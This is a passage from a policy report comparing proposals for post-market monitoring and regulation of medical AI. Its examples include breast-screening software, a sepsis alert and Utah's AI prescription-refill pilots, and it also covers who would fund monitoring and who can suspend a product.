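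Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has begun its own review. Any scheme that withdraws expert checks because the AI agrees with reviewers needs reviewers with no financial stake in the result.

### What should regulators ask for?

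Proposals for regulating medical AI fall roughly into four groups, and several organisations support more than one.

John Ayers and colleagues at the University of California San Diego want companies to prove that their AI improves patients' outcomes before they can sell it. DHInsights' *What role should patient outcomes play in AI regulation?* (2024) reports on their article in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers compare AI with new drugs, which need evidence of how patients feel, function or survive, and argue that with such evidence, regulators could drop many technical requirements. Their main example is a widely used AI that warns of sepsis. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients who developed the condition, and hospitals might not have bought it if they had known this.

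It's a strong example, but an accuracy study was enough to expose that fault. The proposal would be very slow for a screening AI. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and almost five years to report on interval cancers, while the product used in Germany's PRAIM study had ten updates in 20 months. If every update needed a new trial, companies could hardly improve their software. If updates were exempt, hospitals would soon be using versions that no trial had tested, and would still have to monitor them.

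In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose concentrating monitoring on AI products that are both unpredictable and able to cause serious harm. They call a product unpredictable if it may give different answers to the same input, whether the input is repeated immediately or after a long interval. Some of these products would periodically undergo their original tests again, as described earlier. For others, hospitals would record errors, safety events and bad outcomes during normal use. Products outside the target group would need only the ordinary safety processes for medical devices.

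This would spare hospitals much pointless work, but the definition could leave out mammography AI. In Aberdeen, Mia would have given the same image the same score throughout the study, but its recall rate roughly tripled because an equipment upgrade changed the images. A better rule would also cover products that depend heavily on equipment or patients that may change.

The American Hospital Association also wants monitoring to depend on risk, with requirements that range from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance. It thinks vendors should be responsible for monitoring, because hospitals often can't see how the software works. It supports letting a company that provides a detailed monitoring plan get several uses of its AI cleared with fewer applications. It also wants to exempt software that only supports a clinician's decision, as long as the clinician reviews the recommendation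 independently. Schabacker doubts that human review protects patients much when it is only nominal.

Manufacturers mostly want to keep the existing system. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus. They argue that a separate system for AI would duplicate the quality management systems companies must already have, which are procedures for handling complaints, dealing with faulty products and learning from problems after sale. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient groups and health care providers, also supports the FDA's existing framework, with compulsory studies after sale for high-risk products.

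The manufacturers are right that the legal duty to monitor already exists, but the data they would use is incomplete. Olympus mentions device logs and complaints. Logs could have revealed the jump in recalls in Aberdeen, but they don't contain later diagnoses, and a woman can't complain about a missed cancer until she learns of it. Existing quality systems would work much better if hospitals had to send manufacturers the outcomes.

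Others want hospitals to build shared monitoring systems. AMIA (2025), an association for health informatics, recommends continuous monitoring that includes clinical outcomes, with data shared across institutions. ECRI's project for the FDA could become such a system. Coleman and Pencina also propose a shared registry for the products they would target. Hospitals that use the same AI would compare summary figures without sharing patients' records. If one hospital's results were much worse than the others', the cause might be its machines or how its staff used the AI.

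Of these ideas, only pooling directly supplies enough patients to track rare outcomes such as interval cancers. It requires hospitals to record the same things in the same way, and to link each AI result to a diagnosis that another hospital may make years later. A voluntary registry would also miss some of the places where AI is most likely to fail. The American Hospital Association says that many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff and money for monitoring.

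### Who pays, and who can stop a product?

| Approach | Main supporters | Who would pay for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome trials before sale | Ayers and colleagues | Manufacturers, with more public money for regulators |
| Monitoring of risky products | Coleman and Pencina; American Hospital Association | Manufacturers and hospitals, but the funding is unsettled |
| Existing quality systems | AdvaMed, Medical Device Manufacturers Association, Olympus | Manufacturers |
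| Shared monitoring | AMIA; ECRI | Hospitals supply data and staff time, and the FDA is paying ECRI to develop a method |

Manufacturers will probably pass their costs on to hospitals through higher prices. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join a voluntary scheme partly out of fear of lawsuits. The same fear could also discourage a company from looking for faults that nobody else would find. The FDA can order some manufacturers to collect data under a law known as Section 522, but its powers are limited and it lacks the staff to use them much more widely.

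Public funding avoids some of these conflicts. EDITH's £10 million is about £15 per woman, which is cheap for a comparison that could settle how a whole country screens. But the research grant lasts only a few years, and monitoring has to continue for as long as the NHS uses the software.

The power to act is also divided. A hospital can stop using an AI, a manufacturer can recall it, and national regulators can order it off the market. ECRI or a shared registry can only warn them. Regulators usually need good evidence of danger to force a recall, and for a screening AI that evidence may take years to collect.

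Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end a pilot at any time and for any reason. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla permission for only 12 months. The company is responsible for monitoring and can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Because the permission is temporary, the burden is on the company to show why it should continue, whereas a regulator has to justify taking an approved product off the market.

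Schabacker advises hospitals to decide who can override, suspend and reinstate an AI before they install it. For breast screening, they also need to decide who would read the mammograms while the AI is suspended. If England no longer had enough readers, switching off a faulty AI would mean stopping screening, and the people in charge might reasonably conclude that it was better to keep using it.
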